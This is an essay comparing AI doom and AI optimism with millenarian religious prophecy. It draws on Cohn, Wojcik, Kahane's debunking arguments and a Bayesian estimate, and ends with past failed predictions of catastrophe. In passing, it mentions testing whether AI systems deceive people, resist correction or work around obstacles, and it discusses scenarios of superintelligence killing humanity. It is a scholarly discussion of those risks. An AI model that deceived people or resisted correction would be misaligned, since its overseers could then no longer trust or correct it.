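Hughes did not judge whether any of these forecasts was right. He wanted people who think about catastrophe to watch for four errors in their own thinking: excessive optimism, excessive pessimism, a fatalism that makes action seem pointless, and the belief that one person or project has a unique role in saving the world. He added that any of these attitudes may sometimes fit the facts, and called anxiety during the Cuban missile crisis "entirely warranted".

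The anthropologist Beth Singler studied both fear and hope in fieldwork from the late 2010s. She attended a two-day transhumanist conference at a British university, with about sixty people in the room, and read discussions on LessWrong without joining in. One speaker at the conference argued for using technology to phase out suffering and for making people happier from birth, which Singler called "existential hope". Her example of "existential despair" was Roko's basilisk, an argument that a LessWrong user posted in 2010. It holds that a future superintelligence, built to do as much good as possible, might torment simulated copies of people who had known it was possible and had not helped to create it. Yudkowsky banned discussion of the argument and said that it had caused some readers psychological damage. LessWrong members noticed that the punishment resembled the hell they had heard about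 in Sunday school.

The basilisk, with its judge, damnation and test of loyalty, is about as religious as anything on LessWrong. But it is a poor guide to the fear of extinction, because it threatens people who fail to help build superintelligence, and people who fear extinction want nobody to build it. A single banned post also can't show what most members believed. Singler's broader and more useful conclusion is that predictions about AI, like older prophecies, criticise how people live now and call on them to act. In a debate this autumn, reported in The Korea Daily's *AI Doomsday* (2026), she said her concern was how people choose to describe the dangers of AI, not whether AI is dangerous.

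### The story in six stages

The most explicit comparison between AI and a millenarian plot is Ruby Thelot's *The AI Apocalypse* (2026), an essay for the Social Science Research Council, an American research organisation. Thelot divides the plot into six stages and gives an AI version of each. Much of the AI version concerns "alignment", which means getting an AI system to pursue goals that are good for people.

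Her version can be checked against Kurzweil's books and against *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, his colleague at a research non-profit. The 2025 book, the best-known case for near-certain doom, argues that if anyone builds superintelligence with methods like today's, everyone on Earth will die, so governments should stop anyone from building it.

| Stage | Thelot's version for AI | Yudkowsky and Soares | Kurzweil |
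|---|---|---|---|
| Soiled state: the present world is bad | Human bodies and minds are flawed | Absent | Present |
| Prophecy: a warning of what is coming | AI will free people from their bodies | Present, as a warning | Present, as a promise |
| Tribulation: trials that usually leave only the worthy | Job losses and social upheaval | Absent | Partial |
| Existential risk: humanity's survival is at stake | Misaligned AI could end humanity | Present | Partial |
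| Intervention: a higher power or greater wisdom saves humanity | A technologist solves alignment | Partial | Present |
| Utopia: a perfect new order | Abundance, and life as digital minds | Absent | Present |

Yudkowsky and Soares's prediction fits two of the stages well. Their argument doesn't depend on a complaint about the present world, which they want to preserve. The catastrophe they predict would kill everyone, so it couldn't separate the worthy from the unworthy. A treaty against building superintelligence would be a kind of rescue, but it would come from ordinary politics, and they don't think any technologist is close to solving alignment. If superintelligence is built, the sequence they predict ends at the fourth stage.

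Kurzweil's predictions fit the millenarian pattern better. He accepts that machines might destroy humanity but stays enthusiastic, and in his books humanity is saved through technological progress. The tribulation is only partial. Nobody has to suffer before the new age begins, but Hughes notes that people who are slow to adopt the technology may be "left behind", a phrase he connects with the Christian Rapture.

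Thelot assembles a complete millenarian story by taking the prophecy and the utopia from optimists and the existential risk from pessimists. Some people do believe all of it, particularly those who work at AI companies because they think alignment is difficult but possible. That combination does not describe the people she calls "doomers", though. She writes that in both the Christian and the AI story the cataclysm is "necessary for the arrival of paradise", which is wrong about people who fear extinction, because they think the cataclysm would make any paradise impossible.

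Her stages are also loose enough to fit many other stories. Her secular example of the fifth stage is scientists diverting an asteroid at the last second. An ordinary speech about climate change could supply all six stages: a polluted world, a scientific warning, floods and heatwaves, a threat to civilisation, a breakthrough in clean energy, and a prosperous future without fossil fuels. A forecast that matches her stages therefore makes a good story, but a stricter list is needed to show that the story is millenarian.

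### Cohn's five traits

Norman Cohn's definition is stricter because all five of its traits describe salvation. Predictions of doom contain no salvation, so read literally, they have none of the traits. The table below applies the definition more loosely, counting a trait as partial if the predicted disaster has it, and also covers the promises of company leaders. Elon Musk, for example, recently predicted that "money won't matter in 2036", which Kahn (2026) treats as a sermon in *Technofuturism is an Apocalyptic Religion That Wants to Kill Us All*. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, suggested in his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* that powerful AI could help defeat most diseases and lift billions of people out of poverty within five to ten years.

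| Trait of salvation | Doom (Yudkowsky and Soares) | Singularity (Kurzweil) | Abundance (Musk, Amodei) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collective | Absent | Partial | Partial |
| Terrestrial | Partial | Partial | Present |
| Imminent | Partial | Present | Present |
| Total | Partial | Present | Partial |
| Miraculous | Absent | Partial | Absent |

Some of these marks are debatable. AI optimists usually promise benefits to everyone, not only the faithful, although Thelot suspects that only people who can afford the technology would get them. Kurzweil's paradise is partly terrestrial, since it begins on Earth but ends in cyberspace and among the stars. It is certainly total, because he expects "a rupture in the fabric of human history". The much better world Amodei promises would still have politics and work to do, so it falls short of Cohn's perfection.

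Kurzweil relies on a "law of accelerating returns", under which technology keeps improving exponentially through wars, plagues and depressions. He names no supernatural power, but a law that carries history to a good end whatever people do has some of the function of providence, so he partly fits the last trait.

A looser definition of millenarianism would strengthen the comparison with AI optimists much more than with pessimists. According to CenSAMM's *Millenarianism* (2021), the scholar of religion Catherine Wessinger allows salvation to be heavenly as well as earthly and includes secular cases, such as groups that expect help from UFOs. Kurzweil's digital heaven fits her definition, but predictions of doom don't, because it still requires collective salvation.

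Predictions of AI doom also differ from prophecies in that most people who worry about AI state the danger as a probability. In September 2026 a researcher named Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, warning that the people building AI believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade", as quoted in *Yes They Want to Kill Us* (Solnit, 2026). Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the company, publicly agreed and put the odds of extinction this decade above ten percent. *Immanentizing the Eschaton, Nerd Edition* (Gilman, 2026) repeats the complaint that Hubinger made this number up. He may have, and a made-up number makes a guess look more precise than it is. But unlike prophets of the last days, someone who puts the odds a little above ten percent thinks humanity will probably survive the decade.

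This reply works less well for Yudkowsky and Soares, who are close to certain of catastrophe. However, their prediction is conditional on someone building superintelligence, and they give no date by which that must happen.

Another difference is that Yudkowsky and Soares don't promise to save those who believe them. If they are right, they and their believers will die along with their critics. The predicted catastrophe also has a physical mechanism that engineers can study, since a hostile AI system would have to act through computers, machinery and people it had deceived or paid.

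Critics fairly complain that accounts of doom often get vague at this point. Thelot calls the imagined superintelligence "quasi-magical", and Wallens (2026), in *The End of the World As We (Don’t) Know It*, asks how the machines would actually kill people. Defenders commonly answer that a weak chess player can predict that a grandmaster will win, but not which moves will do it. That is true of chess, where the rules and the limits of each piece are known, but nobody knows the limits on what intelligence can achieve in the world, so the answer could excuse almost any gap in a scenario. An author who relies on it too heavily reintroduces something like a miracle.

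The comparison looks different if it includes Yudkowsky's hopes as well as what he and Soares predict in the book. *Silicon Valley has embraced a strange new faith* (Shullenberger, 2026) reports that as a teenager he called the pursuit of superintelligence "the Interim Meaning of Life". He later turned against building it with present methods, but *What AI debates have to do with alchemy* (Farrell, 2026) reports that his ambitions for humanity include perfect health and immortality. Yudkowsky therefore thinks superintelligence could bring either something like heaven or the death of everyone. Vernor Vinge, the mathematician and novelist who popularised the idea of the Singularity in 1993, also thought it could turn out well or badly.

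This double outcome is the best evidence for a millenarian structure among people who fear AI. In Religion News Service's *The grim satisfaction of AI doomsaying*, the religion scholar Russell Johnson notes that both kinds of prediction contain an "if": at least some people will be spared if they are faithful, or if developers align AI with human values. The resemblance is real, but alignment would not divide people the way faith does. In the religious prophecy, the same event brings bliss to the faithful and ruin to the damned. Alignment, if it succeeded, would also spare people who had never heard of it or had mocked it.

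### Apocalypses that people can avert

Many religious movements try to prevent the end of the world they predict. This weakens a common defence of AI doom predictions, which is that the people making them are trying to prevent the catastrophe, whereas millenarians wait for one that God has already fixed. In *Avertive Apocalypticism*, the folklorist Daniel Wojcik (2011) uses the title term for beliefs that predict the world's imminent destruction but hold that people can avert or delay it through particular spiritual or ritual acts. He uses "avertive millennialism" for cases where believers also expect these acts to bring about collective salvation.

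One of his examples is Veronica Lueken, a New York Catholic who reported messages from the Virgin Mary for more than twenty years. The messages warned that a comet, a third world war and other disasters would kill three-quarters of humanity unless people repented and prayed the rosary. Another is the Aetherius Society, a group founded in the 1950s around messages from extraterrestrials. Its members say they store the energy of their prayers in special batteries and release it to avert wars and hurricanes. They credit this work with ending the Cold War.

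Wojcik also includes secular warnings, such as Jonathan Schell's *The Fate of the Earth* (1982), on nuclear war, and Al Gore's film *An Inconvenient Truth* (2006), on climate change. Both describe a possible catastrophe in the hope of moving people to prevent it. Wojcik sees an important difference between these works and most of the religious cases. Lueken's followers could save the world only by obeying instructions from heaven, so even their free choices served a divine plan. Schell based his argument for nuclear disarmament on evidence of what nuclear weapons do, not on a divine plan.

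Warnings about AI belong with Schell's, because Yudkowsky and Soares claim no revelation and anyone may dispute their remedy. It is therefore accurate to call their view an avertive apocalypse, but the term also covers most serious warnings about nuclear war and climate change. It doesn't show whether the quality of their reasoning is closer to Schell's or Lueken's.

Believers in any avertive prediction can take the credit if nothing happens. In 1990 members of the Church Universal and Triumphant, an American new religious movement, built fallout shelters in Montana and chanted to prevent a possible Soviet attack. When none came, their leader, Elizabeth Clare Prophet, said that the group's prayers and preparations had prevented nuclear war. Governments and companies were in a similar position after spending hundreds of billions of dollars on the Millennium Bug, the fault that made older software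 read the year 2000 as 1900. Computers mostly kept working, and Hughes notes that people still argue about how much of the spending was necessary.

Programmers could test their fixes for the Millennium Bug by setting a computer's clock forward, seeing what failed and trying again, whereas Elizabeth Clare Prophet's followers had no way to test whether their chants could prevent a war. Predictions of AI catastrophe fall somewhere between the two, though nearer to the bug. Researchers can test whether present systems deceive people or resist correction, but they can't yet test a superintelligence, and a successful ban on building one would mean that they never could. If governments imposed a ban and humanity survived, nobody could prove that the ban was the reason.

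### The hopeful side

Progressive millennialism describes a good deal of AI optimism. Musk and Amodei expect companies to build the new world through research and investment, and neither thinks the old one has to be destroyed first. Amodei sees the danger of sounding religious, and in the same essay he criticizes people, including the heads of AI companies, who talk about AI's future as if they were prophets leading their followers to salvation. His essay is still the closest thing to a vision of a progressive millennium that a major AI company has published, but it is cautious and includes many estimates of how slowly clinical trials and governments move.

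Kurzweil is harder to classify because he describes progress as continuous, but accelerating until it breaks with all earlier history. Hughes observes that most believers in the Singularity think technology advances by itself, and dismiss the idea that wars, bans or incompetence could stop it. Kurzweil jokes about the comparison with millenarian prophecy in *The Singularity Is Near*, which includes a picture of him holding up the book's title on a sign, like a street preacher in a cartoon.

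Moravec went further in a passage that Hughes quotes. He expected the robots' activities to eventually become incompatible with the Earth's continued existence, and thought that a slower being was "likely to be eaten" by its neighbours. Humans who stayed too long on Earth might routinely end that way, while others expanded to the stars. Moravec welcomed this outcome, yet his prediction is the closest in the literature on AI to catastrophic millennialism, with a doomed old world, a remnant that escapes and a glorious future.

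In autumn 2025 the investor Peter Thiel went beyond analogy and spoke about Christian prophecy itself, in four off-the-record lectures on the Antichrist in San Francisco. Newspapers soon obtained recordings. Thiel suggested that this century's Antichrist would be someone who wants to halt science and who wins power by talking constantly about Armageddon. He named Yudkowsky and the climate campaigner Greta Thunberg as examples of the type. He feared that people frightened of extinction would accept a tyrannical world government in exchange for safety. One can hold that political worry without any theology, but Thiel expressed it through the Bible. He too was warning of a terrible end that people could still avert, so he has more in common with Wojcik's cases than Yudkowsky does.

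The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres have argued that hope and fear about AI share a source. In a 2024 paper they grouped seven movements under the acronym TESCREAL. As Wallens explains, the letters stand for these:

- transhumanism;
- Extropianism and singularitarianism, two variants of it, the second of which looks forward to a merger of humans and machines;
- cosmism, which adds the settlement of space and the creation of virtual worlds;
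- Rationalism, the movement around LessWrong;
- effective altruism, which tries to work out how charity can do the most good;
- longtermism, which gives great moral weight to future generations.

Gebru and Torres trace the whole bundle to twentieth-century Anglo-American eugenics because its adherents want to improve the human species. Wallens uses the idea to explain why people inside AI companies warn of extinction. Unlike a simple division into optimists and pessimists, the thesis accounts for how easily people like Yudkowsky have moved from one side to the other while keeping the same vocabulary and many of the same hopes.

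Hughes and Eli Sennesh objected in 2023 that the acronym lumps together people with opposed politics and treats them much as a conspiracy theory would. The objection has some force, because someone can give a tenth of their income to effective charities without wanting to upload their mind. Similarly, the professors of pandemics and climate change who signed the 2023 Statement on AI Risk did not need any of the seven movements to reach their view. Also, even if all these ideas descended from eugenics, that would not make any of them millenarian.

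Essays calling technological futurism a religion multiplied in the second half of 2026. Shullenberger compared the rivalry between Anthropic, OpenAI and Musk's SpaceXAI to the feuds of splinter sects. Solnit wrote of "worshippers of machines" the week Coxon resigned, and Gilman interviewed Kevin Kelly, the founding editor of Wired, who refuses to believe in either an AI heaven or an AI hell. The charge seems more popular with essayists than with people who argue about AI risk in detail. *Why They Disagree* (2025), which breaks such arguments into chains of reasoning, lists only one speaker who likened talk of doom to a new religion, compared with six who said complacency and denial were delaying safety work.

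Kahn's reasoning is typical of how these essays tend to argue. He first took Musk's remark about money as an economic forecast, found no particular reason to believe it, and concluded that Musk must be offering a religious vision, much like a preacher who tells his flock to hand over their money because the millennium is coming. The comparison is funny and may be fair to Musk, since he sells cars and rockets. But Kahn called the remark a prophecy only after rejecting it as a forecast. An economist who thought AI could make most goods nearly free would take the same remark as an ordinary prediction with a rash date.

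## Whether resemblance to a religion counts against a belief

A close resemblance to a religious prophecy counts against a prediction about AI only if some common cause leads people to believe such stories whether or not they are true. Critics often leave this part of the argument unstated. Thelot writes that because the warnings about AI resemble earlier prophecies, they matter less for policy and are "more interesting as an expression of repressed ancient anxieties". That doesn't follow from the resemblance alone, since a true story can resemble a false one.

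### The debunking argument

The usual explanation for the resemblance is that the belief meets a need religion used to meet. Wood (2024) argues bluntly in *Apocalypse of the Gaps* that fear of AI fills a "god-sized gap" in AI researchers by giving them a holy purpose and a place at the centre of the universe. Religion News Service's *Is a secular religion propelling the AI race?* (2026) reports a more personal version from Émile Torres, who left the evangelical faith of their childhood and took up transhumanism, which filled "a religion-shaped hole".

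With its premises written out, the argument runs as follows:

1. People believe that AI may destroy humanity because the belief meets psychological or social needs, such as a need for purpose or company.
2. Those needs would have produced the belief whether or not AI was dangerous.
3. If something would have produced a belief whether or not it was true, the fact that people hold the belief is no evidence for it.
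4. So the fact that people believe AI may destroy humanity is no evidence that it may.

The conclusion concerns only how much other people's belief counts as evidence. In *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments*, the philosopher Guy Kahane (2011) insists that no debunking argument can do more than this by itself.

The first premise is also harder to establish than it looks. An unreliable cause debunks a belief only if it leaves no room for evidence to have played a part. Kahane points out that Einstein might never have taken up physics if he had been a better musician, and nobody thinks worse of relativity for that. Someone might join LessWrong because they are lonely and then find a good argument there. A need for purpose may explain why someone makes a career of AI safety without explaining why they think AI is dangerous. Kahane distinguishes a person who looks for reasons because of some need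 and finds good ones from a person whose need also determines which reasons seem good. The critic has to show that believers are the second kind of person.

Torres's own story also fits hopeful beliefs better than fearful ones. Transhumanism offers immortality, an obvious substitute for heaven. It is less obvious what need people meet by believing that they and their children will probably be killed, though companionship and a sense of importance are possible answers.

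The second premise is that beliefs about AI are "insensitive", Korman's term in *Debunking arguments* (2019) for beliefs that people would have held even if the facts had been different. We can check this by looking at times when people had the same needs but less dangerous technology. From the 1860s, trains, mass production and electric light changed daily life in the cities, and people talked a great deal about progress. Yet according to Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (2026), they didn't predict a technological apocalypse, and the nearest thing was a worry about coal supplies. A critic could reply that the churches still met those needs then. That is a fair reply, and surveys could test it. If it is right, fear of AI should be most common among people who have lost a faith, and it should stay much the same whatever AI systems can do.

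Korman also describes cases in which a third fact explains both why people believe something and why it is true. Rapid progress in AI could be such a fact, because it frightens people and, if the pessimists are right, also creates the danger. In that case the second premise is false, since there would be less danger and less fear without the progress.

### When the origin of a belief matters

Defenders sometimes dismiss the whole argument as a genetic fallacy, the mistake of judging a claim solely by where it came from. Kahane's example is a medical theory that Karl Marx got his ideas about alienation from having a painful skin disease that causes self-loathing. Even if the theory is right, anyone who wants to reject those ideas still has to find fault with Marx's reasons. The philosopher Maarten Boudry, in *Why the Genetic Fallacy is Not a Fallacy* (Blog of the APA, 2021), gives the example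 of Nazi Germany, the first country to ban smoking in public. The tobacco industry emphasized this history when other countries considered bans, but it was irrelevant because overwhelming independent evidence showed that smoking kills.

Boudry nevertheless thinks people are too quick to invoke the genetic fallacy. If a friend says the CIA is tapping his phone, and you then learn that he has persecutory delusions, you will sensibly stop worrying about the CIA. Similarly, people at a séance feel the glass on a Ouija board spell out messages that none of them is consciously producing. Once they learn that their own tiny, unconscious muscle movements push the glass, they have little reason to believe in the spirits. The spirits could still be there, but the séance was the only evidence for them. Yudkowsky, the best-known AI pessimist, takes a similar view in *The Genetic Fallacy*. He notes that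 people trust a chess computer's move, even when they can't evaluate it, because they understand the process that produced it. He therefore can't consistently object when others ask what process produced his own beliefs.

The case that AI is dangerous rests on arguments and experiments that anyone can examine, which makes it stronger than the case against the Ouija board, but it is less conclusive than the evidence that smoking causes lung cancer. The origin of the belief should therefore matter little to a researcher who has worked through the evidence, but much more to a newspaper reader who worries because clever people do.

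Boudry also describes a more specific mechanism than spiritual emptiness. Many psychologists of religion think that human brains detect agents too readily, because an ancestor who mistook the wind for a predator lost less than one who mistook a predator for the wind. On this theory, belief in gods is a by-product of that habit, which could also lead people to see intentions in a chatbot and then to fear them. This is a better debunking argument than the appeal to spiritual emptiness because researchers can test it by measuring whether an AI system works around obstacles to reach a goal, a measurement that doesn't rely on anyone's impression that the system has a mind.

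Any version of the debunking argument that relies on the word "religion" also assumes that religious belief is unjustified. Jong and Visala, in *Evolutionary debunking arguments against theism, reconsidered*, examine whether debunking arguments succeed even against belief in God. A practising Christian who used one against AI pessimists would need to explain why it doesn't also apply to Christianity.

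### Putting numbers on the resemblance

An argument that doesn't prove its conclusion can still give some reason to believe it. Hahn and Oaksford (2007), in *The rationality of informal argumentation*, hold that many textbook fallacies are forms of argument whose strength varies with their content, and they use probability theory to measure that strength. Cook (2011), in *Bad logic, but good statistics*, applies the same idea to arguments about the speaker. A doctor is more likely than an accountant to be right about medicine, so it makes sense to trust the doctor more at first and revise that judgement as evidence comes in.

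Bayes' rule gives the size of the revision. In its odds form it is a single multiplication:

odds after an observation = odds before it × likelihood ratio

The odds of a claim are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false, so a probability of 5% corresponds to odds of 5 to 95, or 1 to 19. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the observation if the claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false. Here the claim is that AI threatens humanity with extinction, and the observation is that people discuss this threat in ways that resemble religion.

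Someone might start with a 5% probability that the threat from AI is real. They might also think that talk resembling a religion would arise with probability 0.8 if the threat is real and 0.9 if it isn't. The likelihood ratio is then 0.8/0.9, or about 0.89. Multiplying the starting odds of 1/19 by 0.89 gives odds of about 0.047, or a probability of about 4.5%, so the resemblance barely changes their estimate. If they think a real threat would produce such talk with a probability of only 0.3, the ratio is one third and the probability falls to about 1.7%.

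The table adds two more cases and a second starting point. All the inputs are invented.

| Chance of religious-looking talk if the threat is real | Chance if it is not | Likelihood ratio | Starting from 5% | Starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.89 | 4.5% | 47% |
| 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.33 | 1.7% | 25% |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 1 | 5% | 50% |
| 0.9 | 0.6 | 1.5 | 7.3% | 60% |

If a debunking argument succeeds completely, people's needs would produce religious-looking talk just as reliably whether or not the threat is real. The likelihood ratio is then exactly 1, so the talk is no evidence for or against the threat, and the probability of the threat stays where it was. To lower that probability, a critic has to make the stronger claim that such talk is more likely when there is no threat.

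That claim has some merit, because a real danger usually leaves evidence, and people who have evidence can argue from it in plain technical language. But it is hard to describe the possible death of everyone without sounding like the Book of Revelation. How much the resemblance counts probably depends on which religious features the critic has in mind. Any honest warning of extinction would be urgent, enormous in scale and full of appeals to act, so these features are almost no evidence either way. A real danger wouldn't require talk of resurrection or a chosen few, so such talk is better evidence that something other than the facts is shaping what people say. However, it is much more common in Kurzweil's promises than in warnings of doom.

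Critics can also go wrong by counting how alarmed people talk but not the fact that they are alarmed. Given that people are alarmed, their talking like prophets may be evidence against the threat. But the alarm itself is probably more likely if the threat is real, since real threats tend to frighten the people who study them. Someone who counts both facts could end up above 5%, as in the last row of the table.

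Even reducing the probability of extinction to 1.7% would not support Thelot's conclusion about policy, because a risk that large would still justify a strong response. A critic who wants governments to ignore the warnings must start from a much lower probability and justify it with arguments about AI.

### Nuclear war and climate change

The best way to estimate these likelihoods is to look at dangers that people understand better. Nuclear weapons can destroy cities. People have talked about them in terms of Armageddon since 1945, and the scientists who founded the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists expressed the danger with a Doomsday Clock. Some people also prophesy catastrophe from climate change, and temperature measurements show that the planet is warming. Neither case suggests that apocalyptic language is rare when a danger is real.

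Such language is also common when there is no danger. UBC Psychology's *Apocalyptic beliefs are no longer fringe* reports that Matthew Billet and colleagues surveyed more than 3,400 Americans and Canadians. In their national sample of 1,409 Americans, nearly a third said the world would end within their lifetime. When so many people are ready to expect the end, almost any large danger will attract apocalyptic talk, and so will many imaginary ones. Both likelihoods are then high, so their ratio is close to 1. Billet's team also found that people who thought the end was near and caused by humans supported more extreme action against global risks, while those who thought divine forces controlled it were less likely to support prevention. This difference gives some reason to doubt that both beliefs come from the same need.

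But nuclear war and climate change may be unrepresentative examples, since they are famous partly because people tell dramatic stories about them. Antibiotic resistance kills large numbers of people every year, yet few people describe it in apocalyptic terms. The comparison is imperfect because antibiotic resistance doesn't threaten extinction, but it is a reason to think 0.8 could be too high.

In *Dreaming of the End of the World*, the philosopher Neil Levy (2024) argues that people's fascination with apocalypse should probably make us discount expert predictions of catastrophe to some degree. Many people enjoy stories about the end of the world without really believing them. In a 2012 poll, 8% of respondents around the world named that December as the date of the apocalypse, yet few seem to have taken out large loans, which they would never have had to repay if the world ended. Levy thinks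 climate scientists are different because they meet high standards of evidence and act on their fears, for example by deciding not to have children. He says it is probably too soon to judge experts who predict an AI catastrophe.

Some of those experts have passed the second half of his test, since Hinton left Google and Coxon resigned from Anthropic. But giving things up shows only that a person is sincere. As Levy acknowledges, some members of doomsday cults also quit their jobs and gave away their money. The belief itself still has to be judged by the quality of the evidence for it.

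### A dispute on the Effective Altruism Forum

In *The Credibility of Apocalyptic Claims*, a 2022 essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, an undergraduate in philosophy and religious studies writing as Ember argued that predictions of AI catastrophe are more like those of apocalyptic evangelicals than those of climate scientists. Ember concluded that effective altruists should give climate change higher priority than AI. The essay was a response to the philosopher Toby Ord, who had put the chance of an existential catastrophe in the next century at 10% from AI and about 0.1% from climate change. Ember was 95% confident that the parallel with evangelicals was real and should make AI predictions at least somewhat less credible, but was unsure by how much.

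Much of the argument rests on track records. One review examined 17 climate models published between 1970 and 2000. All of them correctly projected warming, and ten also matched the observed rate. AI researchers, by contrast, had often promised too much. Japan spent $850 million on its Fifth Generation computing project, which ended in 1992 having produced little. This record is evidence about the forecasters' reliability, whether or not anyone compares AI to Christianity. It is weaker evidence about danger, because those researchers were predicting that AI would soon work, not that it would kill anyone.

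A commenter who had worked on climate for almost ten years replied that environmentalism also has a strong apocalyptic streak. The commenter wrote that in both fields, many intermediate predictions had come true and the catastrophe had not yet happened, and that it was reasonable to discount both, but not AI alone. Ember answered that the problem was particular religious ideas, such as a virtual heaven and a single being that remakes the world, rather than an apocalyptic tone. This is a better argument because it picks out features that a real danger wouldn't need. Still, a pessimist can drop the virtual heaven without weakening the warning.

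Another commenter asked whether the person who first proposed the greenhouse effect, in 1824, was closer to a prophet than a scientist. Temperatures had not yet begun to rise, so the theory had no track record. Ember replied that concern about climate change had joined an existing ecological movement as the threat became more credible. That reply doesn't explain how to judge a sound theory before its predictions can be tested.

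In the most productive exchange, a third commenter listed AI results that had arrived sooner than forecasters expected, including Google's victory over the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Ember had not known about these forecasts and granted that they made AI risk somewhat more credible. AI has advanced so fast since then that the commenter's point is now much stronger, while the religious parallels are about as strong as they were.

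### What believers' agreement is worth

The debunking argument most weakens a piece of evidence that nearly everyone relies on, which is that thousands of intelligent people are worried. Most people can't check the technical case themselves, so they reasonably conclude from this worry that there may be something to worry about. But if those thousands would have been worried whether or not the danger was real, their numbers mean little. Kahane quotes the philosopher Derek Parfit making this point about attitudes that evolution gave us. Since we would all have such an attitude even if it were unjustified, the fact that we all have it is no reason to think it justified, though it may still be.

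Agreement is also weaker evidence when people get their opinions from one another. Suppose ten people say AI is dangerous, and each opinion, taken alone, is twice as likely if AI is dangerous as if it isn't. If all ten reached their opinions independently, the likelihood ratios multiply to 1,024, and someone who started at 5% should be about 98% sure. If nine of them copied the first, the ratio is still 2, and the probability rises only to about 9.5%. Members of the rationalist community read the same essays and often share friends and employers, so their agreement is much weaker evidence than the same number of independent opinions would be. Hinton and Bengio made their careers outside that community, so their worry is harder to explain this way.

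People also choose which communities to join. Kahane gives an example from philosophy. Nearly all philosophers agree that a thought experiment about a pleasure machine refutes the view that only pleasure matters. Many undergraduates are unconvinced, but few of them become philosophers. Similarly, someone who finds the case for AI doom unpersuasive is unlikely to apply for a job in AI safety, so a survey of people who work in the field will overstate how persuasive the case is. Sempere (2023), in *My highly personal skepticism braindump on existential risk from artificial intelligence*, suspects that a similar selection affects which arguments people discover and pass on. He still thinks the risk is important, but he is uneasy about estimates as high as 80% by 2070 and thinks something has gone wrong when people treat doom as almost certain.

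Open disagreement inside a community offers some protection against this, if people disagree about the belief itself. The rationalist writer Ozy Brennan told Religion News Service about parties in the Bay Area where half the guests think the other half are driving humanity extinct. These guests are plainly willing to offend one another, but they are arguing about whether to work at companies such as Anthropic, and most of them already agree that AI could end the world.

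### The critics' motives

The same four steps can be used against people who think AI is safe. Investors believe it is safe because the belief is profitable, they would believe it even if AI were dangerous, and so their confidence is no evidence of safety. The technology newsletter Disconnect comes close to this argument when it notes that Andreessen's firm was one of the biggest promoters of cryptocurrency, and that he wrote his essay on AI after the crypto market collapsed. If he would praise whatever his firm had invested in, we learn little from his praise of AI. But concluding from this that AI is dangerous would be as much of a mistake as concluding that it is safe because Torres once had a religion-shaped hole.

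Money can also affect people who began with safety in mind. The Economist's *The Singularity is Nigh!* recounts how OpenAI's founders set it up as a non-profit so that it would not avoid dealing with the dangers of AI, and how the incentives shifted as large amounts of funding arrived. Critics with no money at stake may dismiss the danger because it is more comfortable to believe that their children will grow up. Torres, a self-described "ardent apostate", may be as biased against their former movement as a convert is in favour of it.

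Defenders who use this argument tend to be as condescending as Wood. In an earlier solo survey, Yampolskiy (2021) compares doubts about AI risk with other kinds of scientific scepticism. He looks for their root causes and suggests interventions that might make them less common among AI researchers, although some of the doubters may have good reasons.

Kahane notes that debunking arguments can succeed against both sides of a dispute at once. If they did so here, nobody's confidence would be evidence, and only the arguments about AI would remain. But motives differ from person to person, and a listener can take that into account. Testimony deserves more weight when it goes against the speaker's interests or their friends' opinion. A researcher who gives up a well-paid job at an AI company to warn about its products is more credible for doing so, and so is a safety researcher who says that the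 danger is smaller than their colleagues think.

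## What past failed predictions of the end show

Critics also point out that people have predicted the end of the world many times and have always been wrong, an argument that doesn't depend on anyone's motives. In April 2026 the writer Ben Landau-Taylor made this argument about technology in Palladium. He starts with the First World War and leaves out religious prophecy, because millenarians expected Christ to transform the world, not machines to destroy it. He argues that the public has since feared one technological apocalypse after another, and that each fear has followed much the same course.

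Intellectuals first describe something that would destroy civilisation if it went far enough, and they are usually right that it would. For example, radioactive cobalt would kill everyone outside a shelter if someone found a way to spread it over the whole Earth. Some of these intellectuals then use looser assumptions to describe how the disaster could happen within ten or twenty years. The careful ones add that this is only a model, but activists, journalists and film-makers leave out the caveats. After twenty or thirty years without a catastrophe, people lose interest, although usually nobody has refuted the original argument.

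Landau-Taylor thinks the mistake is moving from "this could happen" to "this will happen soon", and that AI pessimists have made it too. Stories of machines replacing humanity go back at least to a Czech play of 1920. In his view, Yudkowsky and his followers added the claim that such machines are close, supporting it with elaborate calculations from guessed inputs. He accepts that technology grows more destructive over time, and he doesn't conclude that AI is safe. He wants people to judge each prediction on its technical merits, but thinks the record of failures is a reason to demand a complete argument first.

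### How bad the record is

His earliest case is well supported. In 1932 Stanley Baldwin, a former British prime minister, told Parliament that the next war would wipe out European civilisation, mainly through air power. Clement Attlee, a future prime minister, wanted to put civil aviation under international control for the same reason. Later in the decade, British planners expected bombing to kill about 600,000 people in the first two months of a war. Bombs killed roughly 60,000 British civilians in the six years of the Second World War. But the same war produced the atomic bomb, so those who had expected far more destructive weapons were right.

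The prediction of mass starvation from overpopulation is the clearest failure. In *The Population Bomb* (1968), the biologist Paul Ehrlich wrote that hundreds of millions of people would starve to death in the 1970s. Famines killed far fewer people that decade, and the world now feeds more than twice as many people as it did in 1968.

Landau-Taylor also counts *The Limits to Growth* (1972), which warned that industry would exhaust its raw materials or poison the planet, as a failed prediction. He is right that food, metals and fuel became more plentiful, but the book's main scenario put the collapse in the twenty-first century, so its deadline hasn't passed. Graham Turner in 2008 and Gaya Herrington in 2021 compared the book's scenarios with what had happened since, and found that the world had stayed fairly close to some of them, including one that ends in collapse. This is weak evidence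 for a collapse, because the scenarios look much alike until it begins. Landau-Taylor says wealthy countries have mostly solved pollution, which is fair for acid rain and city smog, but the World Health Organization attributes about seven million deaths a year worldwide to air pollution.

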